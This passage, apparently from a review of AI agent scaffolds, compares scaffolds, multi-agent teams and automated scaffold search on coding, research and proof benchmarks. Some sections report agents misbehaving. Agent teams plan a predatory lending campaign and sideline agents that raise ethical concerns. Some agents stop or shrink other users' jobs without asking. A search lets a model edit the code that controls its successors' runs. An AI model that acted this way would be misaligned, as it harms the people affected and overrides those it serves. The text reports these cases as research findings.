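Separate file tools made much less difference in the experiment that Dan and colleagues ran for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Mini-SWE-agent gave the models only a shell and stopped any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode added tools for reading, searching and editing, with no time limit on commands. The percentages of the 642 tasks solved were:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
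|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Two of the scaffolds had the tools, and Inkling did worst in one and best in the other, so the tools can't explain its results. The contrast with ProgramBench has several possible causes. Fixing a bug involves less writing than building a whole program, and scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. Dan and colleagues also ran the models at their highest reasoning settings, while Hu and colleagues turned reasoning off.

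Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in the Pi scaffold as in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million per solved task in all three scaffolds. A scaffold that halves one model's token use may therefore not reduce another's.

The agent's actions at the end of a run were a better sign of success. With scaffold, programming language and run length held constant, runs in which the agent tested after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, for all three models. For a run with a 90% chance of success, doubling the odds would mean a chance of about 95%. Part of this correlation may come from agents that ran out of time mid-edit, which would leave the task both untested and unsolved.

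An experiment with much smaller models gives better evidence that final checks cause some of the improvement. In *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), the scaffold checks the agent's files whenever the model reports that it has finished, and rejects the report if the checks fail. Switching off five of the six interventions at this stage lowered the average score by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25). Putting the same instruction in the prompt did not make up the difference. The test had only 18 tasks, and larger models probably need less supervision, but the result fits the common pattern of agents stopping before the work is right.

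### How much long instructions add

Written instructions can still help a great deal if they contain something the model needs. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessMinusMinus*, tested this in ALFWorld, the game of household chores, with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. Their full instructions had one paragraph about the kind of chore at hand and one of general guidance. They ran six versions on the same 2,133 games, three times each, including one that replaced the instructions with meaningless text of the same length. The averages were:

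| Instructions | Games completed | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 65.7% | 31,400 |
| Paragraph for this kind of chore only | 62.0% | 28,700 |
| General guidance only | 49.2% | 38,900 |
| General guidance and the wrong chore's paragraph | 48.3% | 43,300 |
| None | 41.7% | 34,100 |
| Meaningless text | 41.4% | 43,300 |

Making the instructions longer did not by itself raise the success rate, and it used more tokens. Most of the gain came from the relevant paragraph, and general guidance added less than 4 points more. The agent also used fewer tokens per game with the full instructions than with none, even though the scaffold sent them with every call, because it needed about 27 calls per game instead of 36. With a much longer set of instructions, written by an optimiser called SkillOpt, the agent completed 63.3% of games in a single run and used 101,300 tokens per game.

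ALFWorld has only six kinds of chore, so a paragraph written from training games can describe almost exactly what the agent has to do. A stronger model on a new task would probably gain less from such a paragraph. Liu and Han's comparison also suggests this, since Claude Code had much longer instructions than mini-SWE-agent but did no better on average. Small tests of instructions are also easy to misread. In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons on 18 terminal tasks, an added instruction raised Codex's score from 56% to 78%. In another on the same tasks, Codex scored 78% without an added instruction and 56% with one.

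### Choosing what to build

The evidence favours scaffolding that gives the model information and checks it can't supply for itself. SWE-agent's editor showed the model the result of each change, and the useful subagents on ProgramBench compared the new program with the real one. General roles and general advice helped less, probably because a capable model already knows roughly what an architect or a careful tester does. For long runs, progress is safest in files and tests, with a summary only for decisions, failed attempts and unfinished work that the files don't show.

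The same part of a scaffold can help one model and hinder another, so teams need to test each part and repeat the tests when they change models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing one element of a compaction policy at a time, and warns that a failure after compaction may have had another cause. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as it approached the context limit. Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the scaffold to prevent this. They now cite those resets as an example of how a scaffold's assumptions can go out of date, as happened with the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5.

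## Several agents working on one task

The subagents that helped on ProgramBench each did a narrow job inside a run that one agent controlled. A scaffold can also divide a whole task among agents that work at the same time. A team can finish sooner, and because each agent has its own context window, the team can take in much more text than one agent could. But the agents have to divide the work sensibly and share what they learn, and they all use tokens.

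### A lead and its workers

In one widely used design, a lead agent splits the user's request into parts and writes a description of each. The scaffold starts a worker for each part with that description and an empty history. The workers reason and call tools separately, usually at the same time. When a worker finishes, it sends the lead a short report, so the pages it read never enter the lead's context. The lead then combines the reports into an answer, or starts more workers if something is missing.

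Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind for questions that take a lot of searching. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. When the lead agent split the task among workers, the team found the right answer. The lead saves its plan before the workers start, because the scaffold truncates its context at 200,000 tokens. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

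Much of the engineering went into the task descriptions. Early versions of the lead wrote short ones such as "research the semiconductor shortage," and one worker then studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers now have the lead give each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Early versions also sometimes started 50 workers for a simple query. The prompt now suggests one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten workers only for complex research.

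Some weaknesses come from the design itself. The lead waits for a whole batch of workers to finish, so one slow search can delay the whole task, and the lead can't redirect a worker that is doing the wrong task.

### Agents that choose their own tasks

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a team without a lead agent. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Each agent had its own copy of the code and ran in an endless loop, starting a fresh session for every task. To claim a task, an agent added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. The agents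 had no other way to communicate.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, the code it generates is less efficient than what GCC, the standard open-source compiler, produces with all optimisations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. By the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. The project is evidence that a leaderless team can build something large, but Carlini reports no run in which a single agent had the same budget, so we can't tell how much the team added.

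The agents divided the work well as long as there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. They got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one large test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler had mishandled some of the selected files, so different agents could work on different bugs.

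In a team with a lead, the division of labour depends on the lead's judgment. Carlini's team instead divided the work using tests that broke the problem into separate pieces, and he spent most of his own effort on those tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Formal proofs also have parts that a computer can check separately, and dozens of agents worked together on the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

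### Teamwork or spending

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Opus 4 as lead and Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This gain is relative, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored about 76%. Anthropic also found that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many. If those ratios held on the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

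Anthropic attributes the gains mainly to the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. That figure is a correlation, and it comes from a different benchmark than the 90.2%. A single agent with four times the tokens might not have matched the team, because it may have no good way to use them once its context is full. The team design helps with a large search by spreading the reading across several context windows. The choice of model also matters. Moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger gain than doubling the number of tokens for Sonnet 3.7.

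When all the material fits comfortably in one context, the advantage of using several agents mostly disappears if a single agent gets the same compute budget. Stanford researchers compared a single agent with five team designs on two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning, as The Decoder reports in *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Across four models, the single agent almost always matched or beat every team. The researchers argue that every handoff between agents risks losing information. Teams did better than the single agent when the input text had been badly corrupted, and they helped weaker models more. The tasks involved no tools, so the result is weak evidence about web research.

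In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) compared a single agent with six team designs on ten benchmarks, some of which involved tools, using GPT-4.1 for every system. Five of the teams scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points below the single agent and cost more, while the sixth's difference from the single agent was within the noise. In a separate comparison on GAIA, a system that created its workflow as it ran scored 66.7%, over 20 points above the best rival that didn't use Claude, a team with a fixed structure. Teams may work better when their structure can adapt to the task, but the difference in models could also explain much of that gap.

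Teams of newer models have produced broadly similar results. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on a programming benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant, for Sol at medium effort. A user who wants a better result could instead raise a single agent's reasoning effort.

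A team of agents can also appear to benefit from teamwork when its advantage comes from having more freedom. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a shared forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the core code to which the researchers had confined the independent agents. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to find flaws at similar rates per token. They had only 12 flaws in common, which is a good reason to use both.

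### What the workers added on ProgramBench

The AI company Cohere published a more detailed comparison in October 2026, which the Japanese technology site @IT describes. Cohere built a minimal scaffold to change one design choice at a time. It ran the scaffold mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol on all 200 tasks of ProgramBench, where the agent can't read the reference program's code. The score is the average share of hidden tests that the agent's program passes.

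At first, the researchers gave the team little instruction beyond having the lead assign independent tasks to the workers. The single agent scored 52.1% and the team 61.8%. The researchers then told both to investigate and plan, write the code, and verify it, in that order. With these instructions, the single agent scored 57.7% and the team 63.1%. The gap fell from 9.7 points to 5.4 because the instructions helped the single agent much more than the team. Part of the team's original advantage probably came from working in a more orderly way, which a single agent can also do when told to.

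The teams of Sol agents cost 4 to 7 times as much as the single agent. To see where that money was useful, the researchers let the lead use workers for only one of the three stages and do the rest itself. They also tried Luna, the cheapest model in the same family, as the worker:

| Stages with workers | Workers | Score | Cost of all 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Sol | 63.2% | $510 |
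| Investigation and planning | Sol | 63.6% | $249 |
| Investigation and planning | 16 Luna | 61.8% | $155 |

Using workers only to investigate and plan therefore kept the whole gain at about half the team's cost. If the $510 team cost 4 to 7 times as much as a single agent, the single agent cost roughly $70 to $130, and the $249 team still cost about 2 to 3.4 times as much as the single agent.

Cohere's explanation is that an agent can learn how the original program behaves only by running it. Each investigating worker ran it about seven times regardless of team size, so larger teams gave the lead more information. The score rose from 59.6% with two Luna workers to 61.8% with sixteen. Adding workers to write or verify code helped only up to four. Beyond that, additional coders only split the same plan into smaller pieces, and scores fell slightly.

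This agrees well with the ProgramBench experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which subagents that studied the reference program helped and general roles such as architect hurt. Sixteen workers run the reference program about 110 times between them. A single agent could also run it that often, although the output would take up much of its context. The comparison doesn't show how well a single agent would score if its instructions required this.

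The best job for a worker also seems to depend on how much the task leaves to investigate. Commit0-Lite, where agents complete Python libraries from documentation and tests, leaves less to investigate, and having workers write the code was best in eight of ten team set-ups. Cohere treats this result as only suggestive because a single agent already passed every test on 12 of the 16 tasks.

### When teams do worse

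Teams are a poor fit for work that has to happen in order. If a share $s$ of a task is sequential and $n$ agents divide the rest evenly, the task takes

$$s + \frac{1-s}{n}$$

of the time one agent would need. When half of the work is sequential, sixteen agents still need 53% of the time, and no number of agents can bring it below 50%. This is the best case, since it ignores the time agents spend on handoffs and the information they lose. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of team design, model and task in controlled conditions and found that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks.

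Programming is harder to classify, because parts that look separate often depend on each other. Suppose four agents divide the 40 features of the sales-reporting tool, and one of them discovers that one supplier writes dates with the day before the month. If it doesn't tell the others, they will build reports that misread those dates, and each agent's own tests may still pass.

Researchers at Stanford measured the effect of such dependencies with a benchmark for pairs of coding agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best agents of early 2026 lost nearly half their ability when two of them shared the work. Successful pairs sometimes divided up roles or files or negotiated over a conflict, but agents rarely did any of this, according to *CooperBench* (2026), the paper on the benchmark.

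Newer models have fewer conflicts, though sometimes only because the agents avoid working on the same files. In another experiment for Anthropic's study of multiagent systems, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Teams of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but abandoned most of their changes when the changes conflicted, especially in the larger teams. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but each agent mostly kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged their changes reliably. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

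Agents also duplicate work because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a team to have each member build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler, although they could have coordinated. Several automated researchers with the same prompt might well settle on the same idea. Engineers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also found planning agents that unknowingly designed the same feature twice in different places, The Decoder reports. In an earlier version of Cursor's system, an agent assigned to resolve conflicts created more bottlenecks than it removed.

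Group discussion doesn't reliably bring out what each agent knows. In one test, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

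Teams of agents tend to compromise even when they know which member is the expert. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams averaged the expert's view with everyone else's and did worse than the expert alone. Larger teams did even worse, a pattern that simple averaging would produce. If the right answer is 100, the expert says 100 and everyone else says 60, a team of four averages 70 and a team of eight averages 65.

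Dividing the work can also mean that no agent takes responsibility for a constraint on the whole task. Infobae describes a study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme with 12 simulated business and software tasks. In all 12, teams scored higher than single agents on the commercial goal and lower on ethics. When a bank asked for new lending ideas, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending. The team planned a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the wider problem, and they ignored or left out agents that raised ethical concerns. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with two older models, but a safety test of one agent clearly doesn't show that a team of them is safe.

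### Agents with different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams without a common task, in which each agent serves a different person but all share a resource, such as a calendar or a budget. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, and the teams did worse on average in all four. The coordinator had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly, while the team's agents had to ask one another, but separate assistants in ordinary use would have the same disadvantage.

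In one setting, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator completed 64% of the value of the best possible plan, and the team completed 30%. Without messaging, the team completed 7%. Many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents more often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users beat the coordinator.

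More communication sometimes lowered success. In a fully booked clinic, agents for urgent patients had to move routine appointments and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could exchange messages and 81.0% when they couldn't, though both could read shared notes on each patient. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls and the Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had known all the facts in 80% of cases. Often that agent had booked a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day booking, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time, but it didn't have those instructions.

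In a third setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. Agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in context only 47% to 67% of the time, because it could check out before the scaffold delivered the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of plain reruns. Letting only a lead check out, the sort of fix that had worked for the shared budget, succeeded in 47%.

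## Scaffolds that models learn or write for themselves

A rule that stops an agent from checking out until it has read its messages makes up for a weakness in the models that Paliskara and colleagues tested. A later model might read its messages unprompted, and the rule would then only slow it down. Engineers build a lot of scaffolding to compensate for such weaknesses, so better models could make much of it redundant.

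### Techniques that move into the weights

Step-by-step prompting is the clearest case of a scaffold that models have learned. Wei and colleagues had to put worked examples in the prompt to get PaLM to write out its reasoning, but reasoning models now do so without them because developers train them to. The developer gives the model many problems with known answers and adjusts the weights to make text that led to right answers more likely. Attempts that work through the steps are right more often, so the model learns to write out the steps. The examples then add little, and engineers can delete them from the scaffold.

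Guo and colleagues expect a cycle of this kind for agents in general, in which a good scaffold produces records of successful runs, developers train the next model on those records, and the new model then works best with a different scaffold. Older parts of a scaffold can even lower performance. Zhang and colleagues cite an agent at the software company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

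Training can give a model habits, but not facts about its current task. A model can learn to request a rerun of a program after every edit, but something else has to run the program and return the output. Zhang and colleagues base much of their case for scaffolds on this. They argue that a better model makes fewer errors, but that how the system responds to an error depends on the scaffold and doesn't improve with the model.

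The second half of that argument goes too far. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Pi scaffold had no default time limit, and GPT-6 Astra made up for this by setting its own on 56% to 67% of its shell calls. But the model still needed a shell that accepted a time limit and reported when a command had exceeded it.

### Have the gaps shrunk?

If models learn in training to do what scaffolds used to do for them, the choice of scaffold should matter less for newer models. The usual evidence is the SWE-bench Verified scores that Guo and colleagues collected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores spanned 20 points across scaffolds, while Opus 4.5's scores differed by less than a point between mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, and OpenHands, which is far more elaborate.

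The contrast is weaker than it looks. The older model's lowest score, 33.6%, is dated June 2024, while at least some of the other runs used a version of the model from October of that year. Without that score, the older model's range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 4.6 points. Including Anthropic's own scaffold, which scored 80.9% with Opus 4.5, widens the newer model's range to 4.1 points. The still older GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, so the gaps on this benchmark probably did shrink, but the two Claude models are poor evidence for it. The runs also differed in settings such as how long the model could reason.

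Tasks that the best models still mostly fail provide better evidence. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), agents upgrade software from one version to the next. Opus 4.6 completed 31.3% of the tasks in one scaffold and 32.2% in another, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points. Both of Opus 4.6's scores are too low for a ceiling to explain the small gap. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 51 hardest tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold, while Inkling, a weaker model, solved between 21 and 32 depending on the scaffold.

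Other results from 2026 go the opposite way. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks, many of which mix several languages. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.923 out of 1 in Claude Code and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex, the largest gap in the study. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four. These scores are each pairing's best run out of three, so they all overstate typical performance. Taking Opus 4.8's best result on each task still gives 0.927 in Claude Code and 0.786 in Codex, so bad luck doesn't explain its gap.

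Guo and colleagues compared results for 20 models that had each been run in at least three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% to 49.6%, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. These scores come from a leaderboard, and teams often tune their scaffolds to the benchmark, so the top scores are probably somewhat inflated.

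Scores also differ widely between scaffolds in programming. *ProductWebBench* (2026), which has agents make successive changes to websites, reports that swapping the scaffold changed Sonnet 4.6's score by 8 points and a second model's by more than 10. On SWE-bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues list Opus 4.5 at 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. In Starace's GAIA experiment, too, a stronger model gained more from changing the scaffold than weaker ones did.

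So scaffolds do not generally matter less as models improve. A better model can do without many kinds of help, but a scaffold that hinders it can also reduce its performance more. The small gaps between scaffolds mostly come from programming tasks in which every scaffold gives the model a usable terminal.

Even where scores differ widely between scaffolds, a new model can improve performance more than a new scaffold. GPT-5's best Terminal-Bench score was 49.6%, in Codex. Its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 54.0% in Terminus 2, a plainer scaffold in which GPT-5 had scored only 35.2%. A team that spent the months between the two models improving its scaffold for GPT-5 could have done better by waiting, unless it needed the agent in the meantime.

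### Models that fit one scaffold

Developers have to train an agent inside some scaffold, and the model adapts to that scaffold's tools and message formats. *Finding the Right Fit*, by Li and colleagues, cites two studies of this effect. Kyungmin Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when their tools changed. The other study is of Polar, a system that trains a model inside existing scaffolds by intercepting their calls to it. One model gained 22.6 points from training in Codex but only 0.6 from training in Qwen Code, its developer's own scaffold, probably because it had already learned most of what Qwen Code required.

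This is a reason to use a model in its developer's scaffold, though as a rule it often fails. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 in Codex and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code did notably better than in mini-SWE-agent. They also searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much. In the PolyWorkBench results, both Claude models did worst in Codex, as expected. But GPT-5.5 did better in two other scaffolds than in Codex, and GLM-5.2, which comes from a different developer, did best in Codex.

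Li and colleagues tested the rule on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with these pass rates:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| The developer's own | 49.2% | 55.6% |

Neither model did best in its developer's scaffold. On two other benchmarks, Claude Code was best for Claude, but Codex was never best for GPT. A scaffold's extra cost did not predict a higher score either. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower.

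Each pairing ran only once per task, and Claude led by only five tasks in OpenHands, so the claim that the ranking reverses is weakly supported. The difference between OpenHands and Pi is much less likely to be due to chance. Claude led by 8 points in OpenHands but trailed by 30 in Pi, and this 38-point swing is about three times the standard error even if results on the same task are treated as independent.

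Sometimes a model and a scaffold fit badly for a mundane reason. In OpenHands, the model Kimi K3 kept calling the edit tool without the text it was supposed to insert, and the scaffold ended 48 runs because of such repeated failures. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi didn't keep making this error there. On all three benchmarks, Kimi scored best in openJiuwen.

A scaffold can also change how a model works without changing its total score. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from its code. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and a scaffold called CORE-Agent, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Part of that difference is ordinary variation between runs. The model's method differed more clearly, as it read its answer off an image of a chart in 62% of runs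 in CORE-Agent, compared with 3% in Claude Code.

### Letting an agent write the scaffold

Since nobody can reliably predict which scaffold will suit a model, it makes sense to try many, and software can do the trying. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, define the goal as finding

$$H^* = \arg\max_H \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,],$$

where $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is the record of a fixed model's run on it in scaffold $H$, and $r$ is the score. Each scaffold is a single Python file. The search works as follows:

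1. Run a few existing scaffolds on a set of search tasks, and save the source code, scores and full logs of each in a folder.
2. Have a coding agent read the folders, work out why runs failed and write new scaffolds.
3. Run the new scaffolds on the search tasks and save their code, scores and logs in the same way.
4. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, run the best scaffolds on test tasks whose results the agent never sees.

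Meta-Harness uses Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as its coding agent. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The agent can open any log from any earlier round, whereas AlphaEvolve shows the model only a selection of earlier programs with their scores. In the most demanding experiment, the agent read a median of 82 files per round.

One search started with two scaffolds that each combined a structural repair with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than before. The agent noticed that both used the rewritten prompt and suspected that the prompt was hiding the effect of the repairs. It tested the repairs without the prompt and, after further setbacks, switched to a safer change that only added to the existing scaffold. That version was the best of the search. The agent could have learned from scores alone that the first two attempts had failed, but not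 much about why.

Lee and colleagues measured the value of the logs by also running the search with less information. On a text-classification problem, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the agent could read everything, 41.3% when it could read only code and scores, and 38.7% when it could read code, scores and written summaries of the logs. Sampling new scaffolds independently reached 44.2%, slightly more than the 43.3% from OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues likewise found that evolution often added little to plain sampling. Every method could run the same number of scaffolds, but reading logs takes tokens, so Meta-Harness probably used more computation.

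The winning scaffold's score also fell on new test examples from the same three datasets, as the winner's curse would predict, though these examples may also have been harder. It scored 48.6%, still 7.7 points ahead of ACE, the best scaffold that people had designed, and put less than a quarter as much text in the context as ACE did. Most of the lead came from one dataset about criminal charges, where it scored 45% and ACE scored 29%.

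On nine datasets not used in the search, the same scaffold averaged 73.1% and ACE averaged 70.2%. That 2.9-point lead is respectable for new tasks, but it is well under half the lead on the original datasets. Getting the full benefit would require repeating the search for each new kind of task.

In a second experiment, the search wrote a program that picks solved problems to show a model before it attempts a new olympiad problem. On 200 unseen problems, this program raised the average accuracy of five models, four of which had not been used in the search, by 4.7 points. Choosing similar problems by ordinary keyword search raised it by 3.4 points. Automated design therefore added about 1.3 points over a method that an engineer could set up with very little work.

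The result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the least informative. Lee and colleagues searched for scaffolds and scored them on the same 89 tasks because they thought the benchmark was too small to split. With Opus 4.6, their scaffold passed 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two scaffolds the search started from. The 1.7-point lead is about one and a half tasks, and picking the best of many candidates could produce a lead that small by luck.

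People still have to choose the tasks and the scoring rule for an automated search. The search also lets a model edit the code that controls runs of its successors or of another model. Guo and colleagues recommend testing on unseen tasks, making every change reversible, and requiring human approval for changes with serious consequences.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

An agent can also build its scaffold partway through a job. Anthropic's models did this in the second of two attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means writing it in Lean, including every step that a human reader would skip.

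The first formalisation took 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after the project moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph linking each theorem to the smaller ones its proof needs. If a theorem is too hard, an agent can split it into lemmas, which become new tasks. Other agents can look up which tasks are ready. Each proof has its own file, so agents don't overwrite one another's work.

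When a proof is split into lemmas, a lemma may be false, and agents could waste days trying to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it started, and caught several false ones early. People sometimes suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

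DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, takes the result as evidence that an agent's environment matters as much as the model. The failures before the switch support a large role for the platform, but they aren't a controlled comparison, and some of the failed work makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a second formalisation without Prove2Me. They gave 1,000 agents general programming tools, a shared database and Git. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers, but nobody told them how to organise the work. The runs differed in much more than the scaffold:

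| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Tables the agents made in a database |
| Direction during the run | Occasional human advice | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
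| Starting material | Lean's main library and 106 files adapted from other projects | Lean's main library, 60 statements with their definitions, and 47 lemmas from the first run |

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes how the agents organised themselves. In the first ten minutes, the lead agent created five database tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, sharing notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It then divided the 60 statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes they had proved three. The lead set aside 47 that the helpers judged too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes.

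Later, helpers began creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for the lead. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof relies on. One agent had estimated the chance of proving it at below 1%. About 750 helpers broke it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

That tree is much like the graph at the centre of Prove2Me. The agents still used the kind of structure that had rescued the first run, but they built it themselves from general tools. This is good evidence that a newer model can write coordination software that people previously had to supply, at least for work that splits into pieces a computer can check.

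Comparing the two runs gives poor evidence of how much the change of scaffold contributed to the speed. The second run was about nine times faster because it needed a third of the output tokens and produced them about three times as fast. A larger team can explain the faster output, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce the number of tokens needed. That reduction could come from the better model, the lemmas from the first run, or the 59 intermediate statements, which had already determined much of the route to the proof. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to change them one at a time, for example by giving the older model the same 60 statements and a plain database.

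People still built much of the second scaffold. When Martin and colleagues ran agents on one shared machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and they had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs. So they gave each agent its own virtual machine, without internet access. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. These safeguards don't make up for a lack of ability, so a more capable model is no reason to remove them. Lean was as necessary as in the first run. Because it rejected faulty proofs, the 1,000 agents could organise themselves however they liked.

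## Automated researchers on weak-to-strong training

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would try to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher." *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, argued that existing ways of aligning a model depend on people judging its behaviour, and that people won't be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. If OpenAI could build one automated researcher and confirm that it was aligned, the company could use vast amounts of compute to have that researcher work on aligning its successors. The team set itself a four-year deadline, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured.

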